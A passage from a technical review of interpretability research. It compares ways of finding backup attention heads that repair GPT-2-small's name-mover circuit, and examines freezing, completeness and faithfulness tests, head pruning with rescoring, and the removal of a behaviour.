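- the result of changing one setting at a time whenever a revised protocol moves a published AUC

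## Whether the highest-ranked units carry the repair

The eight labels may be incomplete, since slightly more than half of the compensation among heads comes from unlabelled ones. Ranking one of those heads highly lowers a score's AUC, even though the head may be a real source of repair. An alternative test is to intervene on the score's eight highest-ranked heads and measure how much of the repair stops.

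### Freezing the chosen heads

Gong and colleagues remove the name-movers and then hold a chosen set of heads at the output each had in the intact model. They call this freezing. The frozen heads go on contributing what they contributed before, but they can't respond to the removal. With m for the answer margin, S for the primary set and X for the chosen heads,

freezing loss = m(S removed) − m(S removed, X frozen)

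Freezing the backups removes only their response to the loss of the name-movers, while ablating them also removes what they already contributed in the intact model. Once the name-movers are removed, freezing the eight documented backups lowers the margin by 0.57, and ablating them lowers it by 1.02.

Removing the name-movers changes the input to later layers only, so freezing can affect the result only for the 23 other heads in layers 10 and 11. Two of the documented backups are in layer 9, so all of the 0.57 comes from the other six. A permanent duplicate would also have a freezing loss of zero, even if the answer depended heavily on it.

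### Reproducing the model's response to damage

The completeness test starts from a circuit instead of a set of heads. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if a circuit C contains everything the model M uses for a task, the two should still match after one removes the same heads K from both. With F for the average margin, they wanted

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every possible K inside the circuit. A circuit without backups can pass when K is empty and fail when K is the name-movers. Even their own 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test. A greedy search, which builds up K step by step to widen the gap, found a K with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's margin.

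A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody can try every K. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes completeness as the closest available proxy for whether a circuit and the model run the same algorithm, but treats it as computationally intractable. Gong and colleagues test a single K, the three name-movers, and compare how far the margin falls:

r(C) = m(C) − m(C without S)

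incompleteness = |r(whole model) − r(C)|

The test replaces every head outside the circuit with its average output. If the circuit lacks the backup heads, removing the name-mover heads should do more damage in the circuit than in the whole model. Adding the backup heads to the circuit should shrink that difference.

This version doesn't check whether the circuit can do the task. Suppose the whole model's margin falls from 2.6 to 2.3 and a circuit's falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Both fall by 0.3, so the incompleteness is zero, although the circuit started with less than a sixth of the whole model's margin. A circuit that can't do the task has no margin to lose, so its incompleteness equals the whole model's fall. That fall was 0.28 when Gong and colleagues set the name-movers to zero, and only 5% of the margin when Wang and colleagues used averages instead. By either figure, such a circuit would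 score better than the documented circuit, whose incompleteness is 0.30. The original test avoids this problem because it compares the margins themselves, including the case where K is empty.

### Opposite orders on the two tests

The next table gives both results for each method's top eight heads. The circuit before any addition, which Gong and colleagues call the primary circuit, has an incompleteness of 0.47.

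| Source of the eight heads | Documented backups among them | Freezing loss | Incompleteness after adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented labels | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| CoAx | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Ratio variant of CoAx | 5.75 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 |
| AtP* (GradDrop only) | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| Removed-state ablation effect | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

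The five scoring methods rank in almost exactly opposite orders on the two tests. Co-activation has the largest freezing loss and the worst completeness, while the removed-state ablation effect has the smallest freezing loss and the best completeness. CoAx and its ratio variant are the only pair in the same order on both tests.

AtP* selects none of the documented backups, yet freezing its heads causes more than twice the loss of freezing the documented ones. Of the 23 heads whose layers allow them to respond, six are documented backups, so the loss of 1.36 must come from some of the other 17. The two negative name-movers are the most likely source. McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal that these heads receive from the name-movers and found that they then attended almost equally to both names, with a difference of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Freezing 10.7 prevents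 this shift, so the head keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength after the heads that favoured "Mary" are gone. Ranking heads by their change in direct effect repeatedly selects 10.7, and the top eight from that ranking also cause a large loss when frozen, 1.62.

Freezing therefore gives a high score to any response that helps maintain the margin, including a suppressor that suppresses less. The eight labels are far too narrow if all such responses count as backup, but if backup means only substituting for the name-movers, a large freezing loss can come from heads that are not backups.

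The removed-state ablation effect fails the freezing test because many of the heads it ranks highly come before the name-movers, so freezing them has no effect. Adding these heads to the circuit can still reduce incompleteness, which measures only the gap between the circuit's fall in margin and the model's. Co-activation may pass the freezing test without reducing incompleteness. Its top eight heads in the first version of the CoAx paper included both negative name-movers. If the primary circuit already contains those heads, as the documented circuit does, selecting them raises the freezing loss but adds nothing to the circuit.

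CoAx does reasonably well on both tests but comes first on neither. Its heads have a larger freezing loss than the eight documented backups, and the two sets share only four heads, so some of its other choices probably contribute to the repair without being labeled as backups. Heads 11.1 and 11.6, from the rebuilt list, are good candidates. But CoAx's choices are less dormant than the documented backups. Ablating one of them reduces performance by 0.112 on average in the intact model and by 0.136 once the name-movers are removed. For a documented backup, the reduction rises from 0.046 to 0.102.

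Gong and colleagues read a larger freezing loss as evidence that a set matters to the repair, not as a better score. To decide whether it is the right set, they use a separate comparison with the removal of the documented backups. That reading is defensible, but it depends on the backup labels again. It also means that the freezing result can't show that CoAx is better than co-activation or AtP*, both of which selected heads with more effect on the repair. The random sets are a weak baseline too, because their loss averaged 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.37.

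The same technique can improve a score instead of testing one. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of replacing heads' outputs with those from an alternative prompt. The documented backups scored 0.74 and the name-movers 0.14. When they also held randomly chosen later heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not compensate, the name-movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Their method doesn't need a list of primaries, so it could be used to find the primary set that CoAx needs as input.

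### Measured repair beyond the eight labels

Gong and colleagues also froze heads one at a time to measure how much each one repairs, instead of giving it a yes-or-no label. They then checked whether CoAx ranks the heads in the same order. They tested four primary sets in GPT-2-small with three prompt templates each, for a total of twelve cases. They computed the scores on one set of prompts and measured the repair on another.

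| Primary set removed | Average rank correlation between CoAx and measured repair |
|---|---|
| Name-movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| Heads that steer attention away from the repeated name | 0.066 |
| Heads that detect the repeated word | 0.030 |
| Average | 0.123 |

The correlation is positive in eleven of the twelve cases and averages 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. CoAx therefore contains some information about repair in general, but the average correlation is weak.

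CoAx's correlation with measured repair is weak partly because of the test. When the name-movers are the primary set, 118 of the 141 candidates can't respond to their removal, so they tie at zero repair. With that many ties, even a perfect score could reach a correlation of only about 0.64, and CoAx reaches about a third of that. CoAx also ignores direction, so a head whose effect grows in a harmful way scores highly even though its measured repair is negative. Gong and colleagues report these correlations only for CoAx, so it is unclear whether co-activation or a two-state gradient would have done better.

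In their other test, Gong and colleagues used eight models outside the GPT-2 family and studied how they continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. The primary set is the four strongest induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They used each method to select ten further heads, removed these together with the primary set, and divided the damage by the average damage from removing the primary set with ten random heads. They call this ratio the completion gain, and a gain of 1 means the selected heads were no better than random. The last column of the table uses the next ten strongest induction heads in each model.

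| Model | CoAx | Single ablation | AtP | AtP* | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.80 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 2.62 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
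| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 2.31 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| Average over model families | 6.70 | 4.20 | 6.59 | 6.86 | 3.75 |
| Average without Qwen | 3.55 | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.76 | 3.77 |

Every method in the table, including CoAx, beats random sets on all eight models. CoAx's average gain of 6.70 is about the same as AtP's 6.59 and AtP*'s 6.86, although AtP and AtP* use only the intact model. All three averages depend heavily on Qwen. Without Qwen, single ablation, which did worst on the labelled backups in the first version of the paper, has the highest average.

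This test measures more than repair. Removing a head that does essential work in every condition adds a lot of damage, whether or not that head compensates for the induction heads. Single-ablation scores are designed to find such heads. To isolate the compensation, a researcher would subtract the damage from removing the ten heads while the primary set is still in place, or freeze the ten heads instead of removing them. The results show that CoAx finds important heads in other models, but not that those heads are backups or that comparing two states finds them better than a score from the intact model does.

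### Faithfulness over many circuit sizes

Most methods for finding circuits face a different behavioural test, which leaves the primaries in place. MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, defines faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced by its activation on a second prompt. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that its margin equals the model's. Because f depends on how many connections one keeps, the benchmark calculates it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the curve in two ways:

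CPR = area under the curve f

CMD = area between the curve and 1

Edin and colleagues used the circuit performance ratio (CPR) to test GIM. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises departures from the full model in either direction, so 0 is best. CPR is suited to finding the components that promote an answer, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does, including its suppression of the answer.

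The choice of metric affects which sources of repair a method keeps. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 2.49 for circuits built from EAP-IG scores in the standard way, for GPT-2-small on IOI. The circuits' margin was therefore on average about two and a half times the model's own. Leaving out the negative name-movers raises this ratio, so tuning a method for CPR favors leaving them out, although they account for a good part of the self-repair.

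Both areas also depend mostly on large circuits. Because the size axis is linear, circuits with more than 20% of the connections account for 80% of the area, and those with less than 2% account for about 2%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that nearly every ranking recovers the behaviour once a circuit contains half the model, so they propose a logarithmic scale. On that scale, circuits with less than 2% of the connections would account for about 43% of the area over MIB's range of sizes.

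They also add a measure of necessity, which they call kill:

kill = (m(full model) − m(circuit replaced)) / (m(full model) − m(all candidates replaced))

Adding the backups to a circuit that already contains the name-movers barely changes its faithfulness. It should raise kill, however, because the backups are then replaced along with the name-movers and can no longer compensate for their loss.

CMD barely separates some methods in the MIB results for GPT-2-small on IOI. EAP and both forms of EAP-IG score 0.03, and replacing each connection in turn scores 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random scores. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the usual greedy selection with an exact optimiser that maximises the total score of the chosen connections. The totals were much higher, but faithfulness hardly improved. They take this as a sign that the scores themselves don't closely match the connections' true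 importance.

### Faithfulness against overlap

An AUC for labelled backups measures overlap with an earlier analysis. Hanna and colleagues argue that overlap is no substitute for faithfulness, and they tested this in GPT-2-small. For each of nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit they had found that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. For each pair of tasks, they measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, then ran each circuit on the other's task.

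Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), but most of that correlation comes from circuits that share almost nothing or almost everything. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming an object's category have an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reaches only 0.2 on the category task, so a single overlap value can't predict both. Which components two circuits share matters more than how many, because a few connections, such as the one from the input to the first block of neurons, are often indispensable.

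This is a good argument against trusting overlap as evidence that a circuit works, but a weaker one against labels for backups, because a circuit that omits a backup still works. Hanna and colleagues concede that overlap could measure completeness if hand-found circuits were reliable, which they doubt.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that average faithfulness can also hide failures on individual inputs. Average faithfulness can't be used to choose between two circuits that both keep the model's performance but share few connections, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls strong circuit non-uniqueness. Earlier work had also found that changing a single faithfulness measure can reverse the ranking of methods, so *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways, including whether the search finds a similar circuit on a fresh sample of data.

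### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues asked whether faithfulness reliably measures what it is meant to measure. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size for the same task. Some pairs came from swapping some of a known circuit's connections for others. The rest came from four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. They ran each method 30 times per task.

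Every circuit received two scores. Its faithfulness, F, measures how close its full output distribution is to the intact model's on 100 validation prompts. Its held-out performance, Q, is the share of 100 other prompts on which it gives the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer is wrong. (For a task about completing a range of years, Q counts valid completions instead.) Q was always measured with everything outside the circuit replaced by signals from other prompts. F was measured with that replacement and also with averages and with zeros. A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

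The next table covers pairs from the search methods on four tasks in ordinary trained models.

| Search method | Misranked, signals from other prompts | Average loss in Q for those pairs | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

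Even with the most favourable replacement, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. But the average loss from choosing by faithfulness was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. On IOI, Q is computed from 100 prompts with three replacements each, so a gap of one point is three answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues counted any gap in Q beyond a tiny numerical tolerance, so the order of some pairs might reverse on new prompts. Their rates are better evidence that faithfulness can't separate circuits of similar quality than that using it often leads to a bad choice.

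The choice of replacement signals matters much more than the formula. Among edited circuits for the year task, setting signals to zero misranked 53.4% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Using signals from other prompts misranked only 4.4%. On the same four tasks, F misranked 16.4% of the search methods' pairs when based on differences in logits and 17.6% when based on differences in probabilities, compared with 18.0% for the original measure. Since Gong and colleagues used averages in their completeness test, small differences there, such as 0.24 for CoAx against 0.26 for its ratio variant, deserve little weight.

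Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. A circuit can then score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs with a gap in Q of at least half a point and an average gap of 3.4 points, where F preferred the worse circuit on both sets of prompts. For each pair they worked as follows:

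1. Group the connections outside the circuits by the component that receives them.
2. Pick some of the groups at random and restore the signals those connections carry in the intact model, leaving the other replacements as they were.
3. Recalculate F for both circuits on the validation prompts.
4. If F now prefers the better circuit, check whether the same restoration also works on the held-out prompts.

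They restored ten random selections of groups at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the inputs to a single component.

The replaced signals therefore contribute to the wrong rankings. How much they contribute is less certain, because the search allows up to 50 attempts per pair, and almost any disturbance may reverse the order of two circuits with similar scores. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it turns a right ranking into a wrong one. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it could not have computed, so Geng and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnosis and not as a better measure of faithfulness.

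Their measure, Q, is also behavioural. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism that produces them, so Q shows only that faithfulness misjudges behaviour. To the extent that backups are dormant, neither F nor Q should score a circuit that contains them higher than one with inert heads in their place.

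## Whether missed backups matter for pruning and for removing a behaviour

Engineers use importance scores to prune networks, removing low-scoring units so that the network needs less memory and computation. Researchers also remove units to eliminate one behaviour without changing the rest of the network. If the scores miss a backup, pruning may delete it along with its primary and lose a behaviour that should have stayed. An attempt to remove a behaviour may leave the backup in place, allowing the behaviour to continue.

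### Two cheap removals that are expensive together

One-shot pruning scores every unit once, in the intact network, and then removes the lowest-scoring units together. Suppose we want to remove two of three units, A, B and C. A and B can replace each other, and C has a small function of its own. The invented numbers below are the increases in the network's loss (its average prediction error) from removing each unit.

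| Unit | Cost of removal, intact network | Cost of removal, A already gone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | – |
| B | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 |

One-shot pruning removes A and B, causing total damage of 1.02. If we score the units again after removing A, B has become the most damaging unit to remove, so we remove C instead and the total damage is 0.22. Removing B and C would cause damage of 0.25. The average for a random pair is therefore 0.50, and one-shot pruning causes about twice that much damage even though all its measurements are exact.

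In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace this problem to the assumption that removing a component has the same effect regardless of which other components are present.

Rescoring also helps with the reverse case. If one unit only processes the output of another, removing the second makes the first useless, and a new round of scoring shows that the first can also be removed without hurting performance.

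Rescoring still measures only the effect of the next removal. Suppose that D and E are useful only together, so removing either lowers performance by 0.3 and removing the other afterwards has no further effect. F and G do separate jobs, and removing each lowers performance by 0.2. To remove two units, a step-by-step search picks F and then G, which lowers performance by 0.4. It misses the better choice of D and E, which would lower performance by only 0.3.

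### Agreement with an oracle

Researchers often judge a cheap pruning score by how well it agrees with an expensive one, which they call the oracle. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, built an oracle for VGG-16, an image network that they had trained further to recognise 200 species of birds. They removed each of its 4,224 feature maps (the outputs of its image filters) alone, recorded the change in loss, and ranked the maps by the size of that change. They then measured each score's agreement with this ranking by Spearman's rank correlation,

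1 − 6 × Σd² / (N × (N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a map's two ranks and N is the number of maps. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for a random one.

| Score | Correlation, raw scores | Correlation, scores rescaled within each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average activation | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Spread of activations | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| First-order Taylor | 0.14 | 0.73 |

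The Taylor score did best here, but only after rescaling, because its raw values differ too much between layers. The result also depends on the network. For AlexNet, an older image network trained on the large ImageNet dataset, raw weight magnitude reached 0.67 and the rescaled Taylor score only 0.55.

This oracle removes one unit at a time, so it misses backups just as the scores it is used to evaluate do. In the three-unit example, the oracle ranks the units A, B, C, from least to most harmful to remove. A score that reproduced this order would have a perfect correlation of 1 with the oracle, but using it to prune two units would remove the worst possible pair. Measuring the oracle more carefully doesn't help. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) recomputed its oracle on test images instead of training images, and the two versions had a correlation of 95.67%. This is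 good evidence that the measurement is stable, but both versions would miss the same backups.

An experiment by Molchanov and colleagues suggests that the effect of removing several feature maps from VGG-16 was not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. They pruned the network step by step from a fixed oracle list, without further training. One list started with the maps whose removal lowered the loss most, and the other with the maps whose removal changed it least in either direction. The second list kept accuracy higher. If the effects added up, the first list should have done better, because it begins by removing harmful maps.

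Their full pruning method already allowed for such dependence. It removed one feature map, trained the network briefly (on 30 small batches of images for VGG-16), and computed the scores again. Rescoring is thus an old idea in pruning, but this method combined it with retraining, which can let the remaining units take over the removed map's function.

### What retraining changes

Another kind of oracle measures the loss after removing a whole set of units, so it includes every interaction within the set. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, asked whether even this measure identifies the sets whose removal gives the best performance after retraining. They trained about 37,000 models. They tried every possible set for a very small network, and many random sets for larger ones, usually removing half the filters in each layer. For each set, they recorded the training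 loss immediately after pruning and the test performance after retraining.

They compared the two orders with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both orders rank the same way minus the share that they rank in opposite ways. They counted the loss after pruning as a valid guide only if τ was above 0.2 in the expected direction and statistically significant. The loss failed this test for ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, a modest image network on a small set of images, and for larger setups, where the loss before retraining had almost no relation to the performance after it.

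If that holds generally, missed backups matter most when nobody retrains the pruned network, which is common for large language models because retraining them is expensive. But the study doesn't test redundancy directly. A random half of the units includes both members of a given pair about a quarter of the time, so in a network with many pairs, most random sets would lose a similar share of the pairs. The results therefore can't show how well a network would recover from a set chosen to keep one member of every pair.

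### Head pruning with and without rescoring

In the first version of the CoAx paper, Gong and colleagues tested rescoring by pruning attention heads from the language models GPT-2-small, GPT-2-large, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-7B, without any retraining. They computed the scores on text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compared the methods with the same share of heads removed. They measured perplexity on separate text from the same collection. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

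Two of the orders use the same measure, the size of the change in the logits when a head is removed. The static order measures every head once in the intact model. The rescored order works as follows:

1. Measure the effect of removing each remaining head, given the heads that are already gone.
2. Remove the head with the smallest effect.
3. Repeat until the model has lost the planned number of heads.

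The paper labels the second order CoAx, but that order ranks heads by the size of their effect in the damaged model, not by how much that effect has grown. This is the right choice for pruning. A head that is essential from the start has a large effect but may show no growth, so pruning by growth would delete it early.

The unpruned GPT-2-small has a perplexity of 47.9. The table gives its perplexity after pruning.

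| Order | 10% of heads removed | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78 | 89 | 214 | 373 | 538 |
| Weight magnitude | 1,428 | 4,884 | 164 | 247 | 443 |
| Wanda | 51 | 2,810 | 192 | 337 | 664 |
| Taylor | 50 | 70 | 97 | 201 | 23,155 |
| Ablation effect, scored once | 50 | 65 | 85 | 113 | 353 |
| Ablation effect, rescored | 50 | 60 | 70 | 81 | 172 |

Beating magnitude and Wanda is weak evidence here, because with 30% of heads removed both do far worse than removing heads at random. Their perplexity then falls as more heads are removed. Gong and colleagues found that these dips recur from run to run, and they describe the two removal orders as unstable. Wanda was designed for individual weights, so it may be unsuited to whole heads. Taylor is the stronger baseline, at least up to 50% of heads removed.

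With half the heads pruned, replacing Taylor scores with a single round of ablation scores lowers the perplexity from 201 to 113 (44%). Rescoring lowers it by a further 28%, to 81. Because perplexity is an exponential, we compare the two gains on a log scale, where ablation scores account for about 63% of the total gain and rescoring for 37%. At 30% pruning, ablation scores and rescoring contribute about equally (7% and 8%), and at 40% rescoring contributes more (18% against 12%).

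Gong and colleagues rescored only their own measure, not the Taylor score, which Molchanov and colleagues had recomputed after every removal. Removing units by a rescored Taylor score might close part of the gap with a fraction of the computation.

The saving would be considerable, because rescoring by ablation is slow. Scoring GPT-2-small once takes 144 ablations. Removing 72 heads one at a time and measuring all the remaining heads before each removal takes

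144 + 143 + ... + 73 = 7,812

ablations, 54 times as many. That is still only minutes of work on a model this small. Pruning the 7-billion-parameter model up to 70% took a few hours on one GPU, which someone who prunes a model once and then uses it for months could easily afford. For individual neurons the cost would be out of reach, since both the number of steps and the number of measurements in each step grow with the number of units.

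The gain from rescoring differed a great deal between models.

| Model | 50% removed: scored once | 50% removed: rescored | 70% removed: scored once | 70% removed: rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 113 | 81 | 353 | 172 |
| GPT-2-large | 44 | 37 | 91 | 52 |
| Qwen-7B | 91 | 54 | 1,341 | 240 |

On Pythia-1.4B, rescoring made almost no difference, and with 60% and 70% of the heads removed, the difference between the two orders was within noise. Gong and colleagues conclude that the gain grows with model size, and they suggest that larger models have more backups to protect. Their results support this only weakly, because the trend depends on Qwen-7B, which also comes from a different family. With half the heads removed, rescoring lowers perplexity by 28% in GPT-2-small, 16% in the larger GPT-2-large, hardly at all in the still larger Pythia-1.4B, and 41% in Qwen-7B.

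It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from protecting backups. Rescoring responds to every kind of interaction between heads, including when a head becomes useless because the heads it depended on are gone. A direct check would find pairs of heads where removing either one alone does little damage but removing both does a lot, and count how often each pruning order deletes both.

The revised version of the paper doesn't report the pruning experiment, so the pruning results come from the first version's settings, including effects averaged over all positions in the text. That average suits pruning, because a pruned model has to predict every word, not only a name at the end. But nobody has shown that the pruning figures would hold under the changes that shifted several of the AUCs substantially.

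### Removing a behaviour

Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model has the opposite problem, because removing the units that carry it in the intact model may achieve very little. In the first version of their paper, Gong and colleagues measured how often GPT-2-small still preferred the right name after they removed different groups of heads. Random guessing between the two names would be right half the time.

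| Heads removed | Share of sentences with the right name preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 3 name-movers | 0.97 |
| Name-movers and 8 random heads | 0.81 |
| Name-movers and 8 documented backups | 0.72 |
| Name-movers and 8 heads chosen by CoAx | 0.70 |
| Name-movers and the next 8 by single ablation | 0.24 |

Removing the three name-movers alone hardly affects the behaviour. Also removing the heads that CoAx chose lowers accuracy about as much as also removing the documented backups. CoAx's heads do more damage than random heads on average, but not consistently. On one of the four draws of sentences, accuracy was slightly lower with the random heads removed (0.81 against 0.85).

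The heads chosen by single ablation do by far the most damage, but they are the worst choice for removing this behaviour. An accuracy of 0.24 means the model picks the wrong name in about three sentences out of four, so it still tells the two names apart but now prefers the wrong one. This would happen if the chosen heads included those that steer attention away from the repeated name, because the components that still copy names would then tend to copy "John". Gong and colleagues describe the result as cutting into the core of the circuit instead of selecting the heads that compensate.

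The size of the damage doesn't identify backups either. In the same version, removing the name-movers and the documented backups lowered the answer margin by 1.15. Removing the name-movers and eight random heads instead lowered it by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The drop varied so much because some random sets included important heads from elsewhere in the circuit.

### Matching a known removal

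For the revised version, Gong and colleagues tested whether removing a set of heads does the same damage as removing the documented backups, rather than how much damage it does. They removed the name-movers and the eight documented backups from GPT-2-small and recorded the answer margin and the probability of every possible next token. Then they removed the name-movers together with each method's top eight heads and measured how far the results were from the first set, using KL divergence for the probabilities. They also measured how much each removal changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. Lower is better in every column.

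| Heads removed along with the name-movers | Distance in margin | Divergence on the task | Divergence on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| CoAx | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Ratio variant of CoAx | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Random heads | 1.24 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Removed-state ablation effect | 1.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Co-activation | 1.79 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| CoAx, places 9 to 16 | 2.03 | 1.38 | 0.86 |
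| AtP* (GradDrop only) | 2.70 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

AtP* comes last on the margin, far behind random heads. Removing the documented backups leaves a margin of 1.27. If the distance is a difference between average margins, AtP*'s distance of 2.70 means that removing its chosen heads leaves a margin of either about 4.0, well above the intact model's, or about −1.4, a clear preference for the wrong name. Neither value is close to 1.27, but the negative one seems more likely because AtP* favours heads that the intact model relies on for its answer.

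Random heads come closer mainly because most of them do little. Removing only the name-movers leaves a margin of 2.29, which is just 1.02 from the documented result. A method that chose eight heads with no effect would therefore score about 1.02 on this test, and CoAx is hardly better at 0.99. The margin doesn't support Gong and colleagues' description of the match as close.

The evidence for CoAx is stronger in the other two columns. The heads it chose change the next-token probabilities much as the documented backups do, with a divergence of 0.17 against 0.47 for random heads, and they disturb unrelated text less than random heads do. The ratio variant does better still on both measures, as expected, since it selects nearly six of the eight documented heads instead of four.

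Removing the heads in places 9 to 16 instead of the top eight shifts predictions on unrelated text six times as much. The experimenters knew from the labels that eight was the right number. Without such labels for a new behaviour, someone who removed sixteen heads to be safe could damage much of what the model does.

Even a perfect match with the documented removal would not remove the behaviour, because the model would still choose the right name in most sentences. In practice, removing the behaviour would mean bringing the margin near zero with little change on unrelated text, and none of these sets has been shown to do this. Earlier groups of heads still push the output towards the right name after the name-movers and their backups are gone, so a complete removal would have to address those heads too.

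### Behaviours with little backup

Some behaviours do not survive the loss of their main units. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models predict whether a sentence will continue with a person or a thing. The next word probably names a person, such as "doctor", after "The victim was examined by the", but is more likely to name a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". They measured a model's preference for people over things as the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

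They searched GPT-2-small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B for the connections responsible. They used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. Then they ablated only the 20 highest-ranked connections in the full model, by giving them the signals they carry on the opposite sentence. This left between 1% and 6% of the difference, while the most damaging of the other groups of 20 that they tried left at least 58%.

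To look for a backup, they deleted the circuit's connections, ran the whole search again on what remained, and tested circuits of many sizes.

| Model | Most of the difference recovered, full circuit deleted | Most recovered, top 20 connections deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.007% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.003% | 1.6% |

The second search found nothing useful in any of the four models, but the ablation already shows a clear contrast with the name-movers. Removing three name-movers left GPT-2-small with 89% of its margin, whereas removing 20 connections here eliminated almost the whole preference. A backup strong enough to matter should have limited that loss, whether or not a search found it.

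Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't exclude a backup spread over many connections, or one that would show up only with a different measure or different sentences. The choice of what to delete also limits the test. One of the highest-ranked connections in these models runs from the input to the first block of neurons, and much of the later network depends on what passes through it. Cutting it would deprive both the primary and a backup near the output of the signal they need. This would be like removing the heads that detect the repeated name in the name-mover circuit, then concluding that the name-movers have no backups, even though the backups use the same signal.

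The replacement signals may also have hidden a backup. They come from a sentence of the opposite kind, so the ablated connections still carry a clear but wrong signal. A backup that responds to a missing signal, as head 10.6 in GPT-2-small seems to, might never have activated.

In the first version of their paper, Gong and colleagues found another behaviour with little sign of backup. In the greater-than task, GPT-2-small must complete a range of years with a later year than the first, and it relies mainly on its neurons. After they removed the primary heads, the heads that CoAx selected did not increase their output (a ratio of 1.01, against 1.00 for random heads). They tried again with 96 groups of neurons as the units. Removing the selected groups lowered the model's preference for valid years by 0.176, while removing random groups lowered it by 0.115 with a standard deviation of 0.094,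 a difference well within the variation between random choices. They concluded that the model repairs this behaviour only weakly. Another possible explanation is that groups of neighbouring neurons are too coarse to separate a backup from the unrelated neurons around it.
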